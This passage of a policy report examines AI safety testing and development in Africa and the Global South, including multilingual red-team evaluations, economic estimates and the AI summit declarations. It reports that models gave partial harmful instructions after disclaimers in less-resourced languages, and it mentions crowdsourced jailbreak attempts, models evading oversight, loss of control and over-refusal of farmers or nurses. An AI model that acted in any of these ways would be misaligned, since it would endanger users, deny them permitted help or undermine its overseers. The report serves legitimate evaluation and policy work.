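Ireri and colleagues argue that tests designed in richer countries transfer poorly because they assume more reliable infrastructure and staffing. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. A test may assume that staff will override a bad recommendation, but this safeguard fails if the connection drops or one nurse is looking after sixty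 patients. Failures can also spread, because a power cut may stop a water pump, a clinic and a disease-warning system at once.

One framework divides risk into a hazard, a vulnerability that lets it cause harm, and people's exposure to it. Its historical comparison is the global malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which relied heavily on spraying. The disease was the same hazard everywhere, but the campaign succeeded in many regions and failed in much of Africa, where health systems were weak and more people were exposed.

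Their proposals therefore start with local conditions. Researchers with little money could study past disasters and work through a few plausible scenarios. Where AI expertise is scarce, foreign specialists could estimate what a model can do, and local doctors and engineers could estimate what would happen if someone used it there. In states with weak institutions, evaluators should identify who or what is supposed to stop an error at each stage, and favour designs that fail safely when nobody intervenes. For conflict zones, they suggest testing whether a model could produce incitement that exploits local ethnic divisions.

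Ireri and colleagues do not think Africa creates its own kind of *misalignment*, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere. But an unfamiliar language or setting may reveal a fault already in the model. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to test in African conditions, since a fault that first appears in Hausa could later appear in English.

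Cost is a barrier, although perhaps a smaller one than they calculate. At their price of $10 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce), 50 million tokens would cost $500, so their estimate of $6,000 a month looks more like a yearly bill for one model. Input tokens, repeated runs and extra models would raise the cost. Running a large open-weight model locally can require equipment worth $40,000 to $300,000 or more, so they recommend using cheaper models for simple tasks, compressing large ones and sharing computing power.

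The paper proposes tests but reports no results from running them. Its definition also leaves out many of the harms that worry Orembo. A credit system that excludes traders for ten years may do great damage, but too slowly to count, and mistranslated health pages would count only if they injured very large numbers of people in a short time. African researchers who adopted the whole framework would still need separate tests for everyday systems.

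### Safety tests in less-resourced languages

National safety institutes have begun to measure the language part of this problem. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise in which government testing bodies checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Kenya was the only developing country involved.

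The languages included Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Korean and Mandarin Chinese. The tests covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and attempts to get around safeguards, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the exercise, published its methods and findings in January 2026 in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The testers checked whether safeguards worked and judged the quality of refusals.

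*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that, in Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Only counting the answers that contain a warning would make such a model look safer than it is. Detecting these incomplete refusals takes someone who reads Kiswahili well enough to judge the whole answer.

Kenya supplied that expertise but had much less control over the test. It annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, while Singapore provided the instruments for applying the agreed harm categories. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines three multilingual projects and finds that only one introduced risks defined from African contexts. Kenya contributed fraud and phishing tasks to that project, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), but others still decided the harm categories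 and the scoring.

In a much smaller study, *LSR*, Faruna (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, 14 harmful test prompts in English and several West African languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English but only 35% to 55% in the West African languages. The refusal rate was lowest in Igala, a Nigerian language.

The test used 14 prompts, so one changed answer moves the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. If each prompt was run once, the model refused about 13 in English and between five and eight in the other languages. That difference is large, but the sample is too small to rank the languages reliably, and newer models may behave differently. The prompts were also meant to provoke failures, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users receive dangerous answers.

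The result agrees in direction with what AI companies themselves report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, acknowledges that safety training can weaken outside English, especially in less-resourced languages. Gaps in safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons matter beyond the countries where people speak these languages, because attackers anywhere could exploit them. An institute in London therefore has good reason to test safeguards in Igala, even if it is concerned only with attacks on London.

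Many developers use a second model to screen requests and answers, but these filters may not solve the problem. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) argues that they mostly reflect Western assumptions and work best in languages with plenty of data. Many filters also apply a fixed list of harms, which makes it harder to add a danger that matters in one country but that the designers did not consider.

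Larger African test sets are now appearing. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile industry association, contains 4,216 verified tests. According to Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants made more than 42,000 attempts to get a model to misbehave, in eight African languages, and about one attempt in ten became a test. That share doesn't measure how often the model failed, because the organisers also removed submissions for reasons such as poor documentation and duplication.

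A model that refuses dangerous requests in Hausa may still give bad medical advice in Hausa. Developers can also raise a model's refusal rate by making it too cautious, so that it turns away a farmer asking about pesticides or a nurse asking about overdoses. Tests in less-resourced languages need to measure how accurate and useful the answers are, as well as how often the model refuses.

### Six ways frontier AI could harm developing countries

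Better tests of today's systems would still leave the dangers that more advanced AI could bring. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, consider systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks. In December 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six channels of harm:

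- *Economic loss:* companies automate work they now buy from poorer countries, and most of the gains go to richer ones.
- *Armed conflict:* AI makes wars more frequent, larger and more destructive in regions that already have many of them.
- *Authoritarian rule:* governments use AI for repression that is harder to end.
- *Manipulation:* AI influences people on a new scale, in societies where trust in technology is often high.
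- *Cultural subordination:* systems built around dominant cultures push others further aside.
- *Loss of control:* advanced systems act against human values, with consequences that could include human extinction.

The first five channels depend heavily on existing weaknesses, such as fragile institutions or reliance on cheap labour. Loss of control is different because a system that nobody can stop could also harm a country with excellent courts and a rich economy.

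Abungu and colleagues do not treat cyberattacks as a separate channel, but the evidence for them has grown quickly. According to the Scientific Panel, frontier models in April 2026 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and worked out how to exploit known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. In the AI Security Institute's December results, models also carried out successful attacks on a simulated network with hardened defenses.

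A bank in Lusaka may run the same version of Linux as a bank in London, so the same flaw exposes both. Software makers can publish a fix that reaches both banks, and AI is helping them find more flaws to fix. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But the London bank probably has more staff to install fixes and deal with a break-in. AI developers also limited their strongest cyber models to selected organisations, which keeps the models from some attackers but also from many defenders in poorer countries.

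Cyberattacks are therefore likely to do unequal damage, though the Panel doesn't break down AI-assisted attacks by country. Richer countries have more online services and more money to steal, so they may face more attacks. Developing countries are at the clearest disadvantage when recovering from attacks, where staff and money matter most.

The evidence on lost service jobs is more mixed. Abungu and colleagues share Stauffacher's worry that automation will take service work away from poorer countries. They add that if cheap labour becomes less valuable, countries that depend on it will earn less from exports, and that advanced robots could later have the same effect on manufacturing. These countries could then lose the main route by which others became richer.

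The best employment figures in the Panel's report come from developed countries. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel also cites International Monetary Fund research that found fewer jobs exposed to AI in emerging and developing economies than in developed ones.

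Lower average exposure to AI could still hide heavy job losses in some places. Most farmers and street traders do work that a chatbot cannot do, which lowers the national average, but a city with many call centres could lose much of its formal employment. In Latin America, exposure to generative AI is concentrated among educated urban workers in formal jobs. These are often the people who pay income tax, and their wages support many other businesses.

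AI could also help some of these workers keep their jobs. The Panel finds that it may narrow differences in skill within a task, so a less experienced support agent in Manila might use it to compete with one in Manchester. Whether companies then send more work abroad or automate it fully will depend on how much human help customers still need. The evidence supports concern about particular service industries, but does not yet show that AI has made developing countries as a group poorer.

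### Orembo's charge and the reply

Orembo accepts that deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve serious attention, but argues that international safety work measures these dangers while overlooking harms that Africans already face. Orembo describes the damage from exclusion and unanswerable automated decisions as "slow violence", which can threaten a person's livelihood without looking like a disaster. The safety session at the Global Dialogue in July dealt mainly with making countries' rules compatible, and Orembo objects that governments had not first agreed on what those rules should protect people from.

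The title of Orembo's article is somewhat too strong, because the joint language tests show that safety institutes can examine African languages, and Kenya has taken part. But the categories tested support the narrower claim, since a test of crime, privacy and intellectual property would not find a biased credit score, a missing right of appeal or an antibiotic that becomes an insecticide. Building institutions that can test for these problems is a separate task, for which Orembo favours a regional body under the African Union.

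The usual reply is that catastrophic risks would reach every country, including those that use little AI. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could still lose electricity in a cyberattack or catch a disease designed with AI. Iluobe and Selvan also point out that structural risks are hard to undo. African governments with limited regulatory capacity may therefore have few ways left to respond if they start studying these risks late.

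This reply gives developing countries a strong reason to care about frontier tests, but it doesn't show that the existing tests are enough for them. Even a danger that reaches every country does its damage through local hospitals, banks and power grids. A laboratory can test whether a model helps an attacker break into a hospital's network, but finding out whether a Kenyan hospital could treat its patients for a week without its network would take a different test, in Kenya.

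## Does work on safety slow development or support it?

Work on AI safety can slow development or support it, depending on the measure. Testing a clinic's software in its patients' language makes the software safer and more useful, while keeping a capable model out of a country denies people there its benefits. Governments and campaigners call both kinds of measure "safety", which is one reason it is hard to settle in general whether safety comes at the expense of development.

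### The case for putting development first

Poor countries are short of money and trained officials. An engineer who spends a year testing models for a regulator can't spend that year repairing the health ministry's records system. *Beyond the Trillions* (Ward 2026), a paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies global poverty, reports that aid budgets fell sharply in 2025. It adds that the countries with the strongest claim to more finance tend to have the weakest systems for spending it, especially in procurement. A new AI regulator would compete with other government agencies for the same few competent officials.

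Delay also harms health and learning. A study in Kenya, covering nearly 40,000 patient visits, found that AI support for clinicians reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. If clinics make 1,000 treatment errors a year without such a tool, a regulator who takes a year to approve it allows about 130 errors that the tool would have prevented. Nobody is likely to blame the regulator, because the patients never learn that a tool could have helped. In Ghana, a maths tutor that works by text message gave pupils nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 each, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

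Safety rules can also favour large foreign companies. Suppose every AI product needs an outside audit that costs $50,000. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford this, but a Nairobi start-up that earns $200,000 a year would lose a quarter of its income. Strict standards may also rule out cheap imports. *The Janus-Face of Innovation* (Muğurtay, 2024) describes a choice for developing countries between affordable AI, much of it Chinese, and stronger governance standards. Muğurtay doesn't advise them simply to take the cheapest offer, since a government with weak courts could use imported AI to spy on its citizens.

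The most general version of the argument treats safety as a luxury good, meaning something on which people spend a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Britain had cotton mills for decades before it appointed factory inspectors in 1833, and on this view poor countries will likewise pay for AI safety once they have met more basic needs. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, comes close to this position in the foreword to the World Bank report. He would leave worrying about human extinction to richer countries, and thinks the more urgent danger for developing countries is missing another technological revolution.

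### How large are the promised gains?

The loss from delaying AI depends on how much it would have contributed to development. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), has the most detailed figures for Africa. It estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by about 4% over ten years with much faster adoption and better infrastructure, but by only 0.4% under present conditions.

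For each sector of the economy, they multiply four numbers and then add up the results:

*productivity gain = sector's weight × share of tasks AI affects × share of users who adopt it × saving on each task*

Each sector's weight is its output divided by GDP. Under present conditions, the weighted sum is a productivity gain of 0.2% over the decade. Extending AI to more kinds of work adds 0.3 percentage points, raising adoption to the levels of richer economies adds 0.8, and larger gains in farming add another 0.8, bringing the total to 2.1%. The remaining 1.9 points of the 4% come from assuming that investment rises along with productivity.

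The farming figure is probably the least certain. In randomised trials in five African countries, digital advice raised yields by up to 15%, and by 20% to 30% when farmers also had complementary inputs, since advice about fertiliser does little for farmers who can't afford any. Schindler and colleagues estimate that wider adjustments, such as workers and capital moving between sectors, have a net effect of about −0.1 percentage points a year. They consider this limited, but it would offset a quarter of the annual gain in the high-adoption scenario if it applied there. However, their main estimates leave out AI-driven research and entirely new kinds of work, so the gains could be larger.

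They don't estimate the cost of a year's delay, but their figures allow a rough calculation if the gains build up evenly over the decade:

| | Present conditions | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP after ten years | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Total extra output over ten years, as a share of one year's GDP | 2.2% | 22% |
| Output lost over ten years by starting a year late | 0.4% | 4.0% |

A year's delay would cost an economy the size of Kenya's, about $130 billion, roughly $500 million under present conditions and $5 billion under high adoption. Delay therefore costs far more in a country that is ready to use AI. In a country that isn't ready, relaxing safety rules would gain little, because the main obstacles are problems such as the lack of reliable electricity, which affects about half of the region's people. Few safety rules would delay AI across a whole economy. Slow approval of diagnostic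 software, for example, need not delay the use of AI to advise farmers.

The World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) makes the much bolder claim that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments close the gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Gill's foreword to the report applies the claim more narrowly, to medical, legal, educational and farming services. Training enough doctors and agronomists can take generations, and AI could make some of their knowledge available sooner.

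This argument is about how quickly expertise can spread and is not based on a growth model. The World Bank itself says definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth or improving services at scale is "hard to find". Fortune (2026), citing the World Bank's June outlook, reported growth of 1.6% a year in GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa. At that rate, the IMF paper's 4% equals about two and a half years of ordinary growth. Both claims could still be right, because a free and correct diagnosis can save a life while adding almost nothing to measured GDP.

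The World Bank also argues that poorer economies have more to gain from AI and face less risk from it. It estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries more productive and puts only 4.5% at risk of automation. Schindler and colleagues find the reverse for sub-Saharan Africa, with about 13% of jobs at significant risk of replacement and almost 10% likely to benefit. The studies cover different countries and measure exposure differently, but their disagreement makes it risky for a government to plan as though its workers' jobs were safe from automation.

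### Is safety a luxury?

Iluobe and Selvan accept that the luxury-good argument has some merit but give two reasons why it is incomplete. One is that many of the risks are already here. African countries now face disinformation, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs, and their dependence on foreign technology is growing while they wait. Unlike a luxury purchase, dealing with these problems may become harder if governments put it off.

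This weakens the analogy but doesn't show that safety should come first, because malaria is also a present problem. A health minister with $1 million could agree with everything Iluobe and Selvan write about disinformation and still save more lives by buying bed nets. The point about dependence is stronger, because a ministry that signs a ten-year contract without the right to move its data may have no cheap way to correct the mistake.

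Their other reason is political. They argue that optimistic talk about AI plays down its limits, and they cite research by Khanal and colleagues on how large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. Governments may therefore neglect safety partly because of this influence, so their choices are poor evidence of how much safety work slows development. This seems to conflict with the complaint that safety rules favour large companies, but both can be true, because a company may lobby against a rule and then benefit when smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

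Iluobe and Selvan go too far in concluding that the trade-off is "largely artificial". Better political debate could change how a government divides its budget, but the same money still couldn't pay for both a nurse and an auditor.

Their scores for national AI strategies also allow a rough test of the luxury-good argument. If safety were a luxury, richer countries' strategies should score higher. But Rwanda and Ethiopia, two of the poorer countries in the sample, scored "Medium-high" on safety, while South Africa, the richest, scored "Medium" and Egypt "Low". This counts against the argument only slightly, because writing about safety costs little compared with employing inspectors. The sample also omits most of the poorest states. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, the World Bank counts only Rwanda as having a national AI strategy.

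Tight budgets limit spending on AI development as well. In November 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warned that high public debt leaves little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. It recommends helping businesses adopt AI through better governance instead. A finance minister who consistently followed this advice might cut a national supercomputer before a small team of safety testers. Running safety tests would cost only $72,000 a year before salaries, even by Ireri and colleagues' rather high estimate.

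### Is safety a precondition for lasting gains?

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the trade-off between safety and development a "false dichotomy" and argue that safety and security are prerequisites for development. They write that people need to trust AI before they will use it, and that laws and trained staff prepare a country to build its own AI industry. They also expect countries that set their own safety priorities to depend less on foreign powers. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, takes a milder view in a foreword to Bengio's report, tying safety in the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions.

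*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), a commentary for Brookings, describes several cases that make the claim in its title plausible. None of them isolates the effect of safety.

Their example of trust is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, which they say spread rapidly because strong security and institutional backing reassured users. Customers would have left a service that lost their savings. But M-PESA also offered a cheap way to send money home in a country where many people had no bank account. Supporters of light regulation could cite M-PESA too, because Kenya's central bank let it launch in 2007, before detailed rules for mobile payments existed.

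It is also unclear whether distrust is holding AI back. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves write that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. In the World Bank's surveys, businesses mainly lacked information and finance, while governments most often cited skills, internet connections and data as obstacles. Safety work may therefore do more to keep trust than to create it. If a clinic's tool harms several patients, people will be more suspicious of the next one even if it is much better, and the World Bank warns that trust will be hard to recover.

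The clearest example of loss is Costa Rica, where a ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost the economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. By the rough calculation above, one attack of that size would cancel slightly more than all the extra output that AI brings in ten years under present conditions, but about a ninth of the extra output under high adoption. Countries that gain less from AI therefore have less room to absorb such an attack.

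But the attack was not a failure of AI safety. Backups, software updates and trained security staff protect a tax agency from ransomware, and testing language models would have done little for Costa Rica in 2022. AI is relevant because newer models can help attackers, and a government that moves more services onto connected systems has more to lose. The case supports spending on cybersecurity, but it does not show how much of the loss a given budget would have prevented.

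Wiaterek and colleagues also cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of their GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The two figures can't both be right, because Africa's GDP would then have been about $41 billion, less than a third of Kenya's.

The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never produced power. Wiaterek and colleagues use it to show what happens when planners ignore local conditions, such as limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards. Politics also played a part, since a new government shelved the plant in 1986, after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos and the Chernobyl disaster. A critic could even argue that fear of an accident deprived a poor country of electricity. The best lesson from Bataan is to assess risks early, because a site survey before construction would have cost far less than abandoning a finished plant. Software is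 easier to abandon, because a ministry can try a tool in ten clinics and withdraw it, as long as the ministry hasn't already rebuilt its services around the tool.

Their last example is India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity and payments. They say India promotes these systems with safety built in from the start, but they don't compare them with a similar system that lacked safeguards. The World Bank draws a different lesson from India's payment network, UPI. The Bank emphasises that many banks and apps can use the same system, which encourages competition and makes suppliers easier to replace.

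Researchers could get better evidence by offering the same tool to similar clinics and varying the safeguards. For example, a nurse might check each recommendation at half of the clinics. Researchers could then see whether the check prevented errors, whether it slowed care, and whether more patients and staff kept using the tool.

### Which trade-offs are real?

Local testing is the strongest example of a measure that serves both safety and development. The World Bank describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from wealthy countries. A local trial would have spared patients needless tests and saved the clinic money. Such trials are rare. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

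Slow testing can still cause harmful delay. A conventional trial may take so long to recruit clinics that the seller has replaced the model before the results arrive. McDonnell (2026), in *Learning at the Speed of AI*, proposes standing trial networks, including platform trials, which keep the same sites and procedures and test new products as they appear. This could make evaluation faster and cheaper, though McDonnell notes that funding, governance and acceptance by regulators need more work.

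Governments can also use their buying power. Public procurement in developing countries averages 13% of GDP, or roughly $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. AI is a small part of that today. A health ministry could refuse to pay for a tool until the seller shows that it works in Kinyarwanda or Tigrinya, without restricting other products on the market. But this depends on skilled buyers, and Ward finds procurement especially weak in the poorest countries.

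Requiring a licence for every AI product would be much harder to justify, because it would delay harmless tools along with dangerous ones and burden small local firms most. The World Bank recommends starting with voluntary industry standards and then applying existing laws where those fail. Voluntary standards are cheap, but a seller with a poor product has little reason to volunteer for an audit. Strict laws that nobody enforces have a similar weakness, since honest firms pay to comply while others ignore them. A better compromise is to require evidence for products whose mistakes could damage someone's health or income, but not for products like a shopkeeper's marketing chatbot.

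Withholding a capable model directly harms development. The restriction may still be right, as with cyber tools that criminals also want, but those who impose it should consider the protection that a bank in Lusaka, for example, loses without those tools.

Duties on frontier developers, such as testing a model before release and reporting serious incidents, place little burden on most developing countries. American and Chinese institutions produce most of the leading models, so they would do most of the testing and reporting. If testing delays a new model by a month, a ministry in Malawi can keep using the old one. These duties also address Gill's advice to leave the worst fears to the rich world, because richer states can pay for the tests while poorer ones share the protection. Abungu and colleagues expect poorer states to suffer badly if advanced AI goes wrong.

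The main exception is open-weight models. The World Bank's strategy relies on local developers adapting models such as Llama and Qwen. The Bank reports that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. A safety requirement that made open release too expensive could hurt developers in poorer countries more than those in richer ones.

The shortage of trained people remains even when a measure is cheap and well designed. Wiaterek and Perlo suggest that regional bodies such as the African AI Council pool scientific talent, so that each country doesn't need its own team of specialists. This would require fewer experts, but those who joined would still have to leave a university, hospital or ministry that needed them.

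## How have AI summits and UN talks combined safety and development?

Governments have mentioned both safety and development at most AI summits and in the main UN texts on AI, but their promises have been uneven. The first two summits produced fairly detailed plans for safety but expressed only general goodwill towards developing countries. Development took up most of the 2026 New Delhi declaration, and safety had shrunk to one short section on security and trust. None of the four summit declarations is legally binding.

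### What did each summit promise?

| Summit | Signatories | Safety | Development | Notable missing names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint study of frontier risks, national policies to match | General support for capacity-building | None among those present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Work on thresholds for severe risk, cooperation between safety institutes | Joint research and training with developing countries | China |
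| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | Little that was new | A public-interest AI platform, research on jobs | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | A voluntary collection of testing tools | Wider access to AI resources, skills and research | Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa |

The UK kept the Bletchley Park meeting small, with about 100 people from some 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ten of the 28 countries were low- or middle-income, counting China. The only African countries were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

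*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries agreed to study the risks together and to write policies suited to their own circumstances. They also said they would "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies that could help developing countries" build capacity, but none promised to design or fund such policies.

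Even fewer countries joined a separate plan for testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, all of them rich, along with the EU and a group of AI companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. India and Kenya had agreed that frontier AI might be catastrophic but did not join the plan to test it. The organisers had a practical reason for this, since most frontier developers outside China worked in the listed countries, but it left developing countries with little say over what the tests would look for.

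Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration that called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". No developing country's leader signed it. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, nine of them developing, signed a longer statement. Both texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

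The ministers' statement has the most specific safety language of any summit text. Ministers planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe unless developers added safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and one that evades human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. They also wanted testing methods that account for different cultures and languages, which is one of the few points in any summit text that clearly addresses both safety and the needs of developing countries.

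China joined the talks in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported. The hosts had invited it only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Brazil, which had taken part at Bletchley, is also missing from the list of signatories.

France ran a much larger event in Paris, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The signatories agreed to launch a public-interest AI platform to narrow the digital divide and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Their statement did not include the severe-risk thresholds. It still lists safe and trustworthy AI among its aims and commends the two earlier summits, so CSIS went slightly too far in concluding that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

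China signed the statement, but the United States and the UK refused. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The UK complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security.

### How many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration?

The 92 names on the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) are those of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances small farmers.

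Most other totals are earlier counts. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 endorsers on 24 February. Colombia seems to have joined last, as it is the only other name on the ministry's list missing from an earlier 89-entry version, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). "More than 90" is correct only if organisations are counted along with countries.

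This was the first summit of the series in the Global South, and the United States, the UK, China and Russia all endorsed its declaration. Twelve African countries endorsed it, up from three at Bletchley but still fewer than a quarter of the continent's countries. Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed in Seoul, are not on the list. A country may be absent because it refused, lacked interest or did not get approval from its foreign ministry in time, so absence is weak evidence of opposition.

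The wide support came with weak commitments. The declaration has seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency, and each has a voluntary initiative. In most cases governments only "take note" of the initiative, which in diplomatic language commits them to nothing. For example, they took note of a charter on spreading access to AI without saying how much computing power anyone would share or with whom.

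The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Its section on secure and trusted AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The governments also wrote "all countries" and never "developing countries", which avoids the question of who should give and who should receive.

AI companies made two further voluntary commitments in New Delhi, one to share evidence on how people use AI and one to improve testing in different languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* reports that the usage data should help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Governments need this data because official statistics are slow and the companies hold most of the records. But if the companies choose which data to release, they can limit what governments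 learn.

### Why did the summits turn towards development?

The hosts' aims best explain when the change began. Leaders meeting in Seoul in May 2024 already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the name eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present France as Europe's AI leader and attract investors, and he announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Inviting 100 countries suited those aims better than holding a small meeting about catastrophic risk.

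India had similar reasons to stress growth. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, puts the investment boost at $200 billion. India is also a developing country, so its aims as host are hard to separate from its demands as a poorer state.

American policy probably influenced the later texts more than the original change of direction. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A year later, the United States endorsed a declaration that still covered access, energy and international cooperation but relied only on voluntary measures. India had good reason to write a text the United States would accept, but no public record of the drafting shows that it removed safety language to do so.

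The UK's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. It had objected that the Paris statement was too weak on security, and the New Delhi declaration contains even less on the subject. Security may have been only part of the UK's reason for refusing to sign in Paris, or it may have decided that a second refusal would do too much diplomatic damage.

Industry pressure is a plausible cause, but there is less direct evidence for it. Companies used the Paris summit to promote new products, and more than 60 European companies and investors backed an initiative pledging €150 billion for AI. But leading AI companies had also attended Bletchley, where they supported safety testing, so their presence alone cannot explain the change. Companies also had different aims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Paris a "missed opportunity", and many of the companies that had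 made safety commitments in Seoul later met them.

Developing countries' demands helped put access and digital divides on the programme, but they do not explain the form the declarations took. A government that wants computing power would presumably ask for a quantity, a price or a fund, and the New Delhi text has none of these. Hosts and rich states could endorse access in general terms while setting aside the expensive requests.

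Some safety work had also moved elsewhere by then. After Bletchley, the UK and the United States created safety institutes, and work began on Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. In Paris, researchers still discussed loss of control at side events. The declarations therefore make governments' loss of interest in safety look greater than it was, although technical institutes cannot replace a political agreement on how to use their results.

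### How have UN resolutions joined safety and development?

The UN combined safety and development more deliberately. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by the United States, whose title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". This wording presents safe AI as a means to development. Countries could endorse the resolution for the sake of either safety or development, which may help explain why it passed by consensus.

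In July, China led a second resolution, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which the Assembly also adopted by consensus, with American support. It included a call for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase clearly relevant to American limits on chip exports. Both resolutions supported safe AI and closing digital divides. They differed more in emphasis than in aims, though they are often contrasted as an American text on safety and a Chinese text on development.

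Neither resolution created an institution. In the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology from September 2024, governments promised to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They also asked the secretary-general to suggest voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. Like the resolutions, the Compact is a political commitment rather than a treaty.

The Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Dialogue's purpose includes "enabling AI to contribute to the implementation of the Sustainable Development Goals" and closing digital divides, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of its topics. Treating development as a purpose and safety as a topic suits governments that put capacity first, but it also gives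 safety a permanent place on the programme, which the summits do not guarantee.

The resolution excludes military AI, and the summits have also kept to civil uses, as the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) confirms. This makes agreement easier but leaves out some of the most dangerous applications.

The two new bodies have limited powers. The Panel supplies evidence, but its co-chairs have chosen not to recommend policies because they think recommendations would politicise its work. The Dialogue can discuss policy but cannot make rules. Brookings reports that the Panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is due to meet only once more unless governments extend it.

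### What did delegates say about safety in Geneva?

More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some accounts have wrongly described all 193 UN members as present.

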